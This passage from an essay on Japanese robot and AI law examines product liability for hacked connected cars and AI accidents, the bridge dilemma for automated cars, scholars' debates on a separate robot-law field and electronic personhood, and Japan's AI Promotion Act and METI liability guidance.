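Under the older consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. American courts found this too vague for complicated machines, but they still apply a similar test to manufacturing defects, foreign objects in food and simple design faults. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a bus passenger who fell blamed the lack of a handrail, and the court let a jury decide without expert evidence.

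For the hacked car, the test is whether consumers are entitled to expect a design that can resist the attack. Hirano says the answer would depend on public attitudes and perhaps on progress in engineering. The test does not directly include the 400 million yen worth of new dangers from the fix, so a car could fail it even though the fix would do more harm than good. A maker could also benefit from the industry's bad record if people hear about so many hacked cars that they stop expecting security.

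Japan's Act says a product is defective if it lacks the safety it should ordinarily have. Courts consider the product's characteristics, its foreseeable use, when the maker delivered it and other circumstances. During the 1994 debate on the bill, a government official told parliament that the standard was what ordinary people expect, including both makers and consumers.

A Japanese judge could therefore consider both the figures in the table and what drivers expect. Hirano argues that Japanese courts already compare designs much as American courts do, although he put "(?!)" beside this claim in his slides. Courts can also consider public attitudes. In a 2012 case about konjac jelly, a sweet that can cause choking, the Osaka High Court considered consumers' awareness of the product when it found no defect. This flexibility makes it hard for the connected car's maker to know in advance how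 much security is enough.

### When nobody can find the fault

Victims may be unable to identify any fault in an opaque system. The malfunction doctrine lets a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and the evidence rules out other causes as the sole explanation.

Hirano's main example is a 2013 ruling in the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars. A driver said her Camry had sped up by itself and hit a building, while Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal. Experts could not settle the matter. The court let the case go to a jury, partly because the car's software did not record its own failures, so the lack of evidence of a fault proved little. Hirano concludes that makers of AI products should keep records that can show what went wrong. The ruling gives this conclusion limited support because it came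 from a single trial court that was deciding only whether a jury could hear the case.

Japanese courts have made similar decisions. In 2013 the Tokyo High Court ruled on a case about a military helicopter that came down after its engine lost power in normal use, despite proper maintenance. The court did not require the claimant to identify the specific defect. However, Japanese victims cannot count on courts to do this. Masato Nakamura (2025), a lawyer who represents people injured by products, told the Consumer Commission in *The Need to Amend the Product Liability Act* (製造物責任法改正の必要性) that before the Act passed, lawyers and scholars had asked for a rule presuming a defect. The government instead left judges to draw inferences case by case.

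For the hacked car, Hirano would ask whether it was fairly new, whether similar accidents had happened, and whether the owner had kept up with maintenance and software updates. These questions work well when a car swerves for no known reason, but they are less useful when a hacker is known to be the cause, because a skilled attacker can break into a reasonably secure car. The victim still needs evidence that the security was inadequate, and would usually do better to propose an alternative design.

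### Duties after sale and foreseeability

The Act covers defects that existed when the maker delivered the product. Makers once had few ways to reach owners after that, but they can now identify the users of connected cars and send them new software. Drawing on the American law professor Bryant Walker Smith, Hirano expects makers' duties after sale to grow as a result.

Suppose someone discovers the weakness in the 100,000 cars two years after delivery. If the cars already lacked ordinary safety at delivery, the Act applies. If they met the standard of the time, the victim would have to argue that the maker was negligent in not sending out the fix once it knew of the danger. In the first version of the example, the maker would struggle to defend doing nothing. In the second, it would have a good reason to keep working on a safer update, but it might still have to warn owners in the meantime.

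Owners have responsibilities too. Hirano argues that the person who can avoid a danger with the least burden should bear the loss, and gives the example of a customer who spills hot takeaway coffee. Making all takeaway coffee lukewarm would disappoint many people, while holding the cup carefully takes almost no effort. Similarly, Hatsuru Morita (2017) of Tohoku University, in *Basic Approach to the Legal Regulation of AI* (AIの法規整をめぐる基本的な考え方), expects that both developers and users will have contributed to many AI accidents. This reasoning could count against a car owner who ignored a security update, but not against a pedestrian hit by the car, who could not have installed it.

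Foreseeability is a harder issue. American makers are liable for a design only if they could have foreseen the danger. In his slides, Hirano asks whether anyone can foresee an accident caused by an uncontrollable and opaque AI, but he does not answer. The answer depends largely on how precisely the maker must foresee the accident. After the Jeep demonstration, any car maker could foresee that hackers might take over a connected car, even if nobody could predict the exact method. Likewise, a maker that uses unpredictable AI can foresee that the AI will sometimes do something dangerous. If the law required makers to foresee the exact sequence of events, those with the least understandable systems would get the most protection from liability.

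Japan's Product Liability Act excuses a maker that proves nobody could have recognised the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at delivery. Courts read this defence narrowly. In a 2005 case about fish that caused food poisoning, the defendant argued that no quick and simple test for the toxin existed anywhere in the world. The Tokyo High Court held that the defence depends on whether anyone could recognise the defect, not on whether anyone could remove the danger. This reading disadvantages a maker that knows its AI can behave unpredictably but cannot prevent it.

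### The bridge problem

In Hirano's bridge problem, an automated car with one occupant is crossing a bridge when a school bus swerves into its lane. It is too late to brake. If the car continues, 30 pupils on the bus will die, but if it turns away, it will fall off the bridge and kill its occupant.

Hirano's slides report an argument by the American law professor Mark Geistfeld that a design is negligent if it saves a car's few occupants at the expense of many bystanders. The argument uses a formula from a 1947 American case, B < PL, under which someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the deaths are certain and every life counts equally, the burden of turning away is one death and the expected loss from continuing is 30 deaths, so a maker that programs the car to continue is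 negligent.

The argument works against a maker that protects its customers regardless of the harm to others, but it is less convincing as grounds for a duty to drive the occupant off the bridge. Suppose, to invent another figure, that continuing has only a 10% chance of killing the pupils. The expected loss is still three deaths, so the car should leave the bridge under the formula, although the pupils would have survived nine times out of ten. The designer would need great confidence in the car's sensors and predictions before accepting such a rule.

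The burden is also larger than one death, because the designer is choosing a rule for every car it sells. Many people may refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice them. If they drive themselves instead, and automated cars are safer than human drivers, the rule could cause more deaths than it prevents.

A third objection is that the law may not demand this sacrifice. Hirano (2022) discusses it in a lecture, *Hypothetical Trolley Problems in Automated Driving* (自動運転に於ける派生型トロッコ問題の仮想事例研究), which examines the 2017 report of a German government ethics commission. The commission refused in principle to trade some lives for others and said that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves, even to save several people. It relied on a court decision that struck down a law allowing the state to shoot down hijacked airliners.

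Hirano thinks the German position is too rigid. He imagines a hijacked plane heading for a nuclear power station, where the people on board will die whatever happens, and changes the bridge problem to match. In his version, the occupant dies either way, and the 30 pupils die too unless the car turns away. The German commission suggested that different reasoning might apply when people are already in imminent danger, although its members could not agree. But the revised case does not support Geistfeld's argument about the original one, in which the occupant would survive if the car continued.

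The choices of Hirano's students depended heavily on who would make the sacrifice. One class voted 36 to 8 to shoot down a hijacked plane, and another voted 10 to 1 to do so. When he gave earlier seminars the original bridge problem, only one or two students each time chose to drive off the bridge. These were small groups of students, not a survey of the public, but their answers are a reason not to assume that ordinary people, whose expectations set Japan's legal standard, want a car that always saves the greater number.

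Hirano doubts that anyone can write a general rule for such cases, but he does not see this as a reason to avoid the question. People can excuse a human driver who has only an instant to react, but the maker of an automated car chooses the car's response in advance. The maker could face a claim from the pupils' families if the car continues, or from the occupant's family if it turns away.

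## Where the scholars disagree and what Japan enacted

Shimpo and Hirano think robots raise enough new legal questions to deserve their own field of law. Other Japanese scholars doubt this. Some think existing law is adequate, while Tatsuhiko Inatani thinks the problem is assumptions that every branch of law shares. Scholars also disagree about whether a robot could be a legal person and whether rules on AI should be binding.

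### Is a separate field needed?

Takato Natsui (夏井高人), a law professor at Meiji University, argued against a separate field of robot law in *The End of Asimov's Principles* (アシモフの原則の終焉, 2017). He says law controls behaviour through norms, so writing norms for something nobody can control is pointless. Industrial robots are controllable because the technical standards define them that way. Natsui prefers a much wider definition of a robot, which covers anything able to adjust its own behaviour through feedback, including chatbots, engineered organisms and even companies. Many of these are beyond human control. He concludes that a separate field would either cover only controllable machines, making it "industrial robot law", or produce norms that cannot work.

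The law can still bind the people behind the machine. Natsui tests how far this goes in four areas:

- **Damages.** A robot cannot owe money, but its owner, operator or maker can. If a cleaning robot breaks its owner's own belongings at home, no outsider has a claim. If the owner lets it loose on a public road and it causes a crash, the owner should always pay in full.
- **Contract.** People already buy from vending machines and automated online shops without asking whether the machine intended anything. Natsui would ask whether buyers received what the display promised, and who has to put things right if they did not.
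- **Intellectual property.** An AI that keeps rewriting its own program gradually replaces the part a human wrote, and the human's copyright fades with it. Natsui compares this to woodland. A forest that grew on neglected land has no author, but the planted and tended woods at Tokyo's Meiji Shrine are partly human work. In the same way, someone who repeatedly selects and corrects an AI's output may have created something.
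- **Crime.** A robot cannot be guilty. A person who smashes an attacking robot cannot plead self-defence, which requires a human attacker, but may be able to plead necessity.

Natsui concludes that existing law can handle most of the practical problems. He makes an exception for machines that are outgrowing the industrial standards, where he thinks lawyers could usefully reinterpret or amend the law. He considers whether robots themselves could hold rights a question for philosophy.

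Natsui's treatment of damages undermines this conclusion. He accepts that nobody can foresee everything a fully autonomous robot will do, which makes negligence hard to apply. He argues that anyone who releases such a robot without limiting where it operates has accepted all the consequences. In a footnote he concedes that this departs from traditional theory, and he offers four possible justifications, such as treating every event as foreseeable or presuming that the owner silently agreed to pay. A rule that needs this much new theory goes beyond routine use of existing law and is the kind of problem that Shimpo and Hirano want a field to study.

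Natsui's point about control is also a better objection to Asimov's laws than to Shimpo's eight principles, which mostly bind people. It has more force against Hirano, who analyses the hacked car using the ordinary tests for defects. Hirano shows that robots make these tests harder to apply, but not that robots need a separate body of law.

George Shishido writes that *The Laws of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (ロボット・AIと法, 2018), which he edited with Masao Yanaga, is neutral on whether "robot and AI law" is possible. He says the answer depends on what people think legal scholarship is for, including whether it should mainly find problems or solve them. He also warns against reading Natsui as underestimating AI, since Natsui expects the strongest AI to be beyond any legal control.

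The book's organisation partly supports Natsui. Most of its 13 contributors start from their own branch of law, and the chapter on contracts discusses vending machines and then computer networks before AI. But some problems do not fit into one branch. Accidents involving automated cars come up in separate chapters on civil and criminal liability. Akemi Yokota's chapter on regulation combines administrative, civil and criminal rules, and distinguishes a general part of robot and AI law, which a field would need, from its special parts. In his 2019 account of the book, Shishido adds that the legal concerns about robots and AI are closely related to information technology law, so the boundary between the two fields is also unclear.

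Inatani, the Kyoto professor who chaired the research committee on robot law and ethics, has a more radical criticism. In *Human-Law-Robot* (人・法・ロボット, 2023), he favours the view that people and technology change each other, much as people and dogs do, and that the law has to evolve with them. He contrasts this with the view that humans control things, under which lawmakers decide in advance what people should be like and restrict technology to match.

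He argues that modern law assumes a rational individual with free will who can follow correct rules set in advance. Complex systems of robots and software break this assumption because their parts interact in ways that designers cannot predict. Cognitive science also suggests that human judgement is systematically flawed and depends heavily on the surrounding technology. Punishing one person for failing to overcome these influences may not make the system any safer.

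He instead proposes "agile governance", in which a company that develops or uses a robot would assess the robot's effect on people's happiness, set goals, take technical measures, monitor the results and repeat the process. Other affected people would take part. Companies that did this sincerely would receive legal benefits, and those that did not would face heavier sanctions.

The approach suits machines whose behaviour changes after sale in ways a fixed rule may not anticipate. But it gives companies a large role in judging their own products. A companion robot might also change what its owner wants, and the owner's later satisfaction would then be poor evidence that the robot had been good for them. Inatani cites government plans to amend nearly 10,000 provisions that require things such as visual inspection or paperwork. These plans show that Japan can update old rules quickly, but a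 government that believed firmly in human control over machines could make the same amendments.

### Could a robot be a legal person?

Electronic personhood would let an AI system or robot hold legal rights and duties, as a company does. Shimpo raised the idea in his November 2016 talk as a response to unemployment. He suggested that the law might one day recognise an "AI person" (AI人), whereas the usual advice to workers who lose their jobs to AI is to look for work that only humans can do. An AI person would have rights and also the three duties that Japan's constitution places on citizens, which are to work, pay tax and have children educated. If a company replaced staff with AI, the AI could pay the tax.

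Taxing automation does not require a new kind of legal person. An AI would have only the money its company gave it, so the company would bear the tax anyway, and parliament could tax the company directly. Natsui points out that a company would remain the same legal person even if machines replaced all its employees. The duty to educate children has no obvious meaning for an AI.

Shimpo approached the idea more carefully in the outline of his November 2017 talk to MIC's law study group. Under the heading of an "electronic legal person" (電子法人), he listed three capacities that Japanese civil law treats separately:

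- Capacity for rights means being able to own property or owe a debt. A newborn baby has it.
- Mental capacity means understanding what one is doing. A contract made without it is void.
- Capacity to act means being able to make binding contracts alone. The law limits this for children.

The outline does not specify which of these an AI should have, but it helps to separate them. A household robot that orders groceries needs some way to make a contract, but it does not need to own the groceries or owe the money, because its owner can do both.

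The roboticist Minoru Asada led a project on electronic personhood from fiscal 2017 to 2020. Inatani and Asada's committee report describes related work in which Yuji Kawai and Asada collected people's views on who was responsible for an accident and why. People assigned less responsibility to the robot than to its user or maker, and the researchers concluded that the public would probably not accept a robot as legally responsible. The report does not give the number of respondents, so this is only a rough guide. The finding also mainly concerns blame, and the law could let a robot hold insurance money for its victims without treating it as guilty of anything.

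Insurance does not require personhood either. Hiroshi Nakagawa, the committee's vice-chair, proposed defining a range in which people could predict how a robot would operate. People would share liability for accidents within that range, and insurance or taxes would pay for accidents outside it. This would help victims more than a claim against a robot with no money, and makers could not escape liability by blaming the robot.

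In *Law, Ethics and Policy on the Protection and Use of Robots* (ロボットの保護・利用に関する法・倫理・政策, 2021), Koichi Nagashima asked instead how the law might protect robots from people. He compared conversational robots with animals, which Japanese law still generally treats as things. But the animal protection law of 1973 makes cruelty a crime, and killing or injuring a protected animal now carries a maximum of five years in prison. Courts have also increased compensation for owners' distress. In 1961, a couple whose cat was killed by a dog received 10,000 yen each, while a 2008 ruling in another pet case awarded each owner 200,000 yen.

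Nagashima attributes these changes to public attitudes, legislation, court decisions and the usefulness of animals. Japan created categories, such as pets and laboratory animals, and set rules for each without having to grant animals rights. He suggests a similar category for humanlike conversational robots, starting with non-binding guidance, but is cautious about making cruelty to robots a crime.

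The comparison shows that the law can protect something without treating it as a person. It is less convincing as a reason to protect robots, because a dog can suffer and nobody has shown that these robots can. Nagashima recognises that robots are not living things, and leaves open whether seeming human is enough to justify protection. A court could compensate an owner who was attached to a robot, as it does with pets, without deciding that the robot itself had been wronged.

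### Voluntary or binding rules

MIC's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*, published in July 2017, cont​ain nine principles for developers: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. The accompanying comments are more specific. Under controllability, for example, developers should consider ways to shut an AI system down or disconnect it from the network.

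Souichirou Kozuka, a law professor at Gakushuin University, analysed the guidelines in *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (2018). He calls them "state-induced self-regulation" because the government organised the drafting but let developers choose whether to comply. Japan had used this method before when officials wanted the public to trust a new technology but feared that an early law would stifle it.

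The guidelines do not address liability. They call for developers to test their systems in advance but do not specify the consequences of failing to do so. Kozuka also worried that, because the guidelines emphasise explanation, a developer might appear to have done enough by explaining how a system works, leaving the user to bear the risk. He suggested the guidelines might serve as a "safe harbour", meaning that compliance would help developers show they had acted in good faith even if it did not fully protect them from liability.

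Shimpo and Hirano both took part in MIC's 2016 conference on AI networks, whose work led to the guidelines. A successor conference drafted the nine principles between October 2016 and May 2017. Kozuka names neither man in describing the drafting, so that account does not show how much of the text came from them.

Some people objected that requirements like these would hold back research. The drafters had tried to address this concern by promising to respect academic freedom and avoid an "excessive burden" on developers. Hirano answered in his book that such requirements were common sense.

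Hirano is right that a developer should expect to make a product safe, but compliance could still be burdensome. Explaining how a self-learning system reached a decision may be much harder than fitting an off switch. Voluntary principles can also gain legal weight if courts use them to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. But Shimpo complained in 2019 that Japan's principles had not even reached researchers, and if that is true, they are unlikely to have held back much research.

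Unclear rules can also discourage work. In its August 2025 slides for a new study group on liability, METI said that uncertainty about how tort and product liability law applied to AI was discouraging its use and development. This supports Shimpo's earlier claim that developers hold back when they are unsure of their legal position, but it is the ministry's assessment, and the slides do not measure the effect.

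### The AI Promotion Act

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. In its outline of the bill, the Cabinet Office justified it with surveys showing low use of AI and low trust in it. Only 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. In Japan, 13% of respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

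The Act mainly addresses the first problem. Its stated purpose is to promote the development and use of AI to improve people's lives and the economy. It defines AI by its ability to replace human cognition, inference and judgement, so it can apply to software with or without a robot body. It creates an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and every minister joins, and requires a national plan for AI. According to the government's summary, the state will also prepare guidelines in line with international norms, investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights, and advise businesses.

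Businesses have a duty to cooperate with these policies, but the Act contains no penalties. In its August 2026 newsletter, One Asia Lawyers Group notes that only one of the 28 articles is really addressed to companies. The details are in soft law, including guidelines that the headquarters adopted under the Act in December 2025. In its second AI plan, from July 2026, the government calls for continuing review of the whole system, including the Act.

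The Act is close in form to the basic law that Shimpo sketched in 2019, although it covers only AI and mentions transparency, which his sketch left out. But it does little to solve the problem that led him to propose a statute, because most standards for companies are still non-binding. Japan has long used basic laws of this kind, so the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced the Act.

### Official guidance on liability

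METI's study group on civil liability began work in August 2025 under Tadashi Otsuka of Waseda University. The minutes of its first meeting list Inatani and Shishido by surname among the members present, but not Shimpo or Hirano. The group aimed to apply existing concepts such as negligence to AI without changing them, which is close to Natsui's view of what lawyers should do.

The guidance that METI published in April 2026 divides AI into two types. With assistive AI, a person makes the final decision and must meet the usual standard of care, which using AI normally neither raises nor lowers. The developer is unlikely to be liable if it clearly explained the system's limits. The guidance cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed a car navigation system down a narrow road and scratched the car on overhanging trees. The Fukushima District Court rejected the claim against the makers because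 the driver was supposed to judge whether the road was safe.

Substitute AI acts without a person checking each decision, so there may be no specific human decision to examine for negligence. The guidance borrows from two Supreme Court cases about thieves who used cash machines. A bank is not automatically at fault when a machine pays someone with the right card and PIN, but it must take care in setting up and running the whole system. Likewise, a company using substitute AI must build it into its work properly and take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

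The guidance lists mobile robots as a possible example of substitute AI. Suppose a hotel's delivery robot knocks over a guest. A court following this approach would ask whether the hotel had kept the robot out of crowded areas, monitored it and responded to earlier near misses. Natsui also wants operators to limit where robots can go, but he would make a hotel that failed to do so pay for all the damage. Under METI's approach, the guest could go without compensation if the hotel had acted reasonably and the robot had no defect. Nakagawa's insurance proposal would cover the guest in that case.

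Some of the guidance is closer to Inatani's position. It treats a company's efforts to manage AI risks as evidence about negligence, and relies on the government's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which use agile governance. Yusuke Iino (2024), a METI official, traces those guidelines back to MIC's 2017 draft in a timeline. A company that follows the guidelines can still be liable, but following them can help show that it could not have foreseen an unusual danger or that its precautions were reasonable. This is a limited form of the safe harbour Kozuka described.

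In a more disputed argument, one speaker at the second meeting, in October 2025, said that people pay less attention when they work with highly accurate AI, so a court should not automatically find them negligent for missing its mistakes. The argument resembles Inatani's view of human judgement, but the minutes do not name the speaker. The final guidance keeps the ordinary standard of care for assistive AI and mentions the effect of very accurate systems only as a point for further discussion.

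METI's examples also leave out Hirano's problem of a car maker having to pay for a fault in another company's AI. The study group did not examine cases in which the AI's developer, the company supplying it in a product or service, and the business using it are three separate parties. An example would be a taxi company that buys automated cars from a maker that bought the AI from another company.
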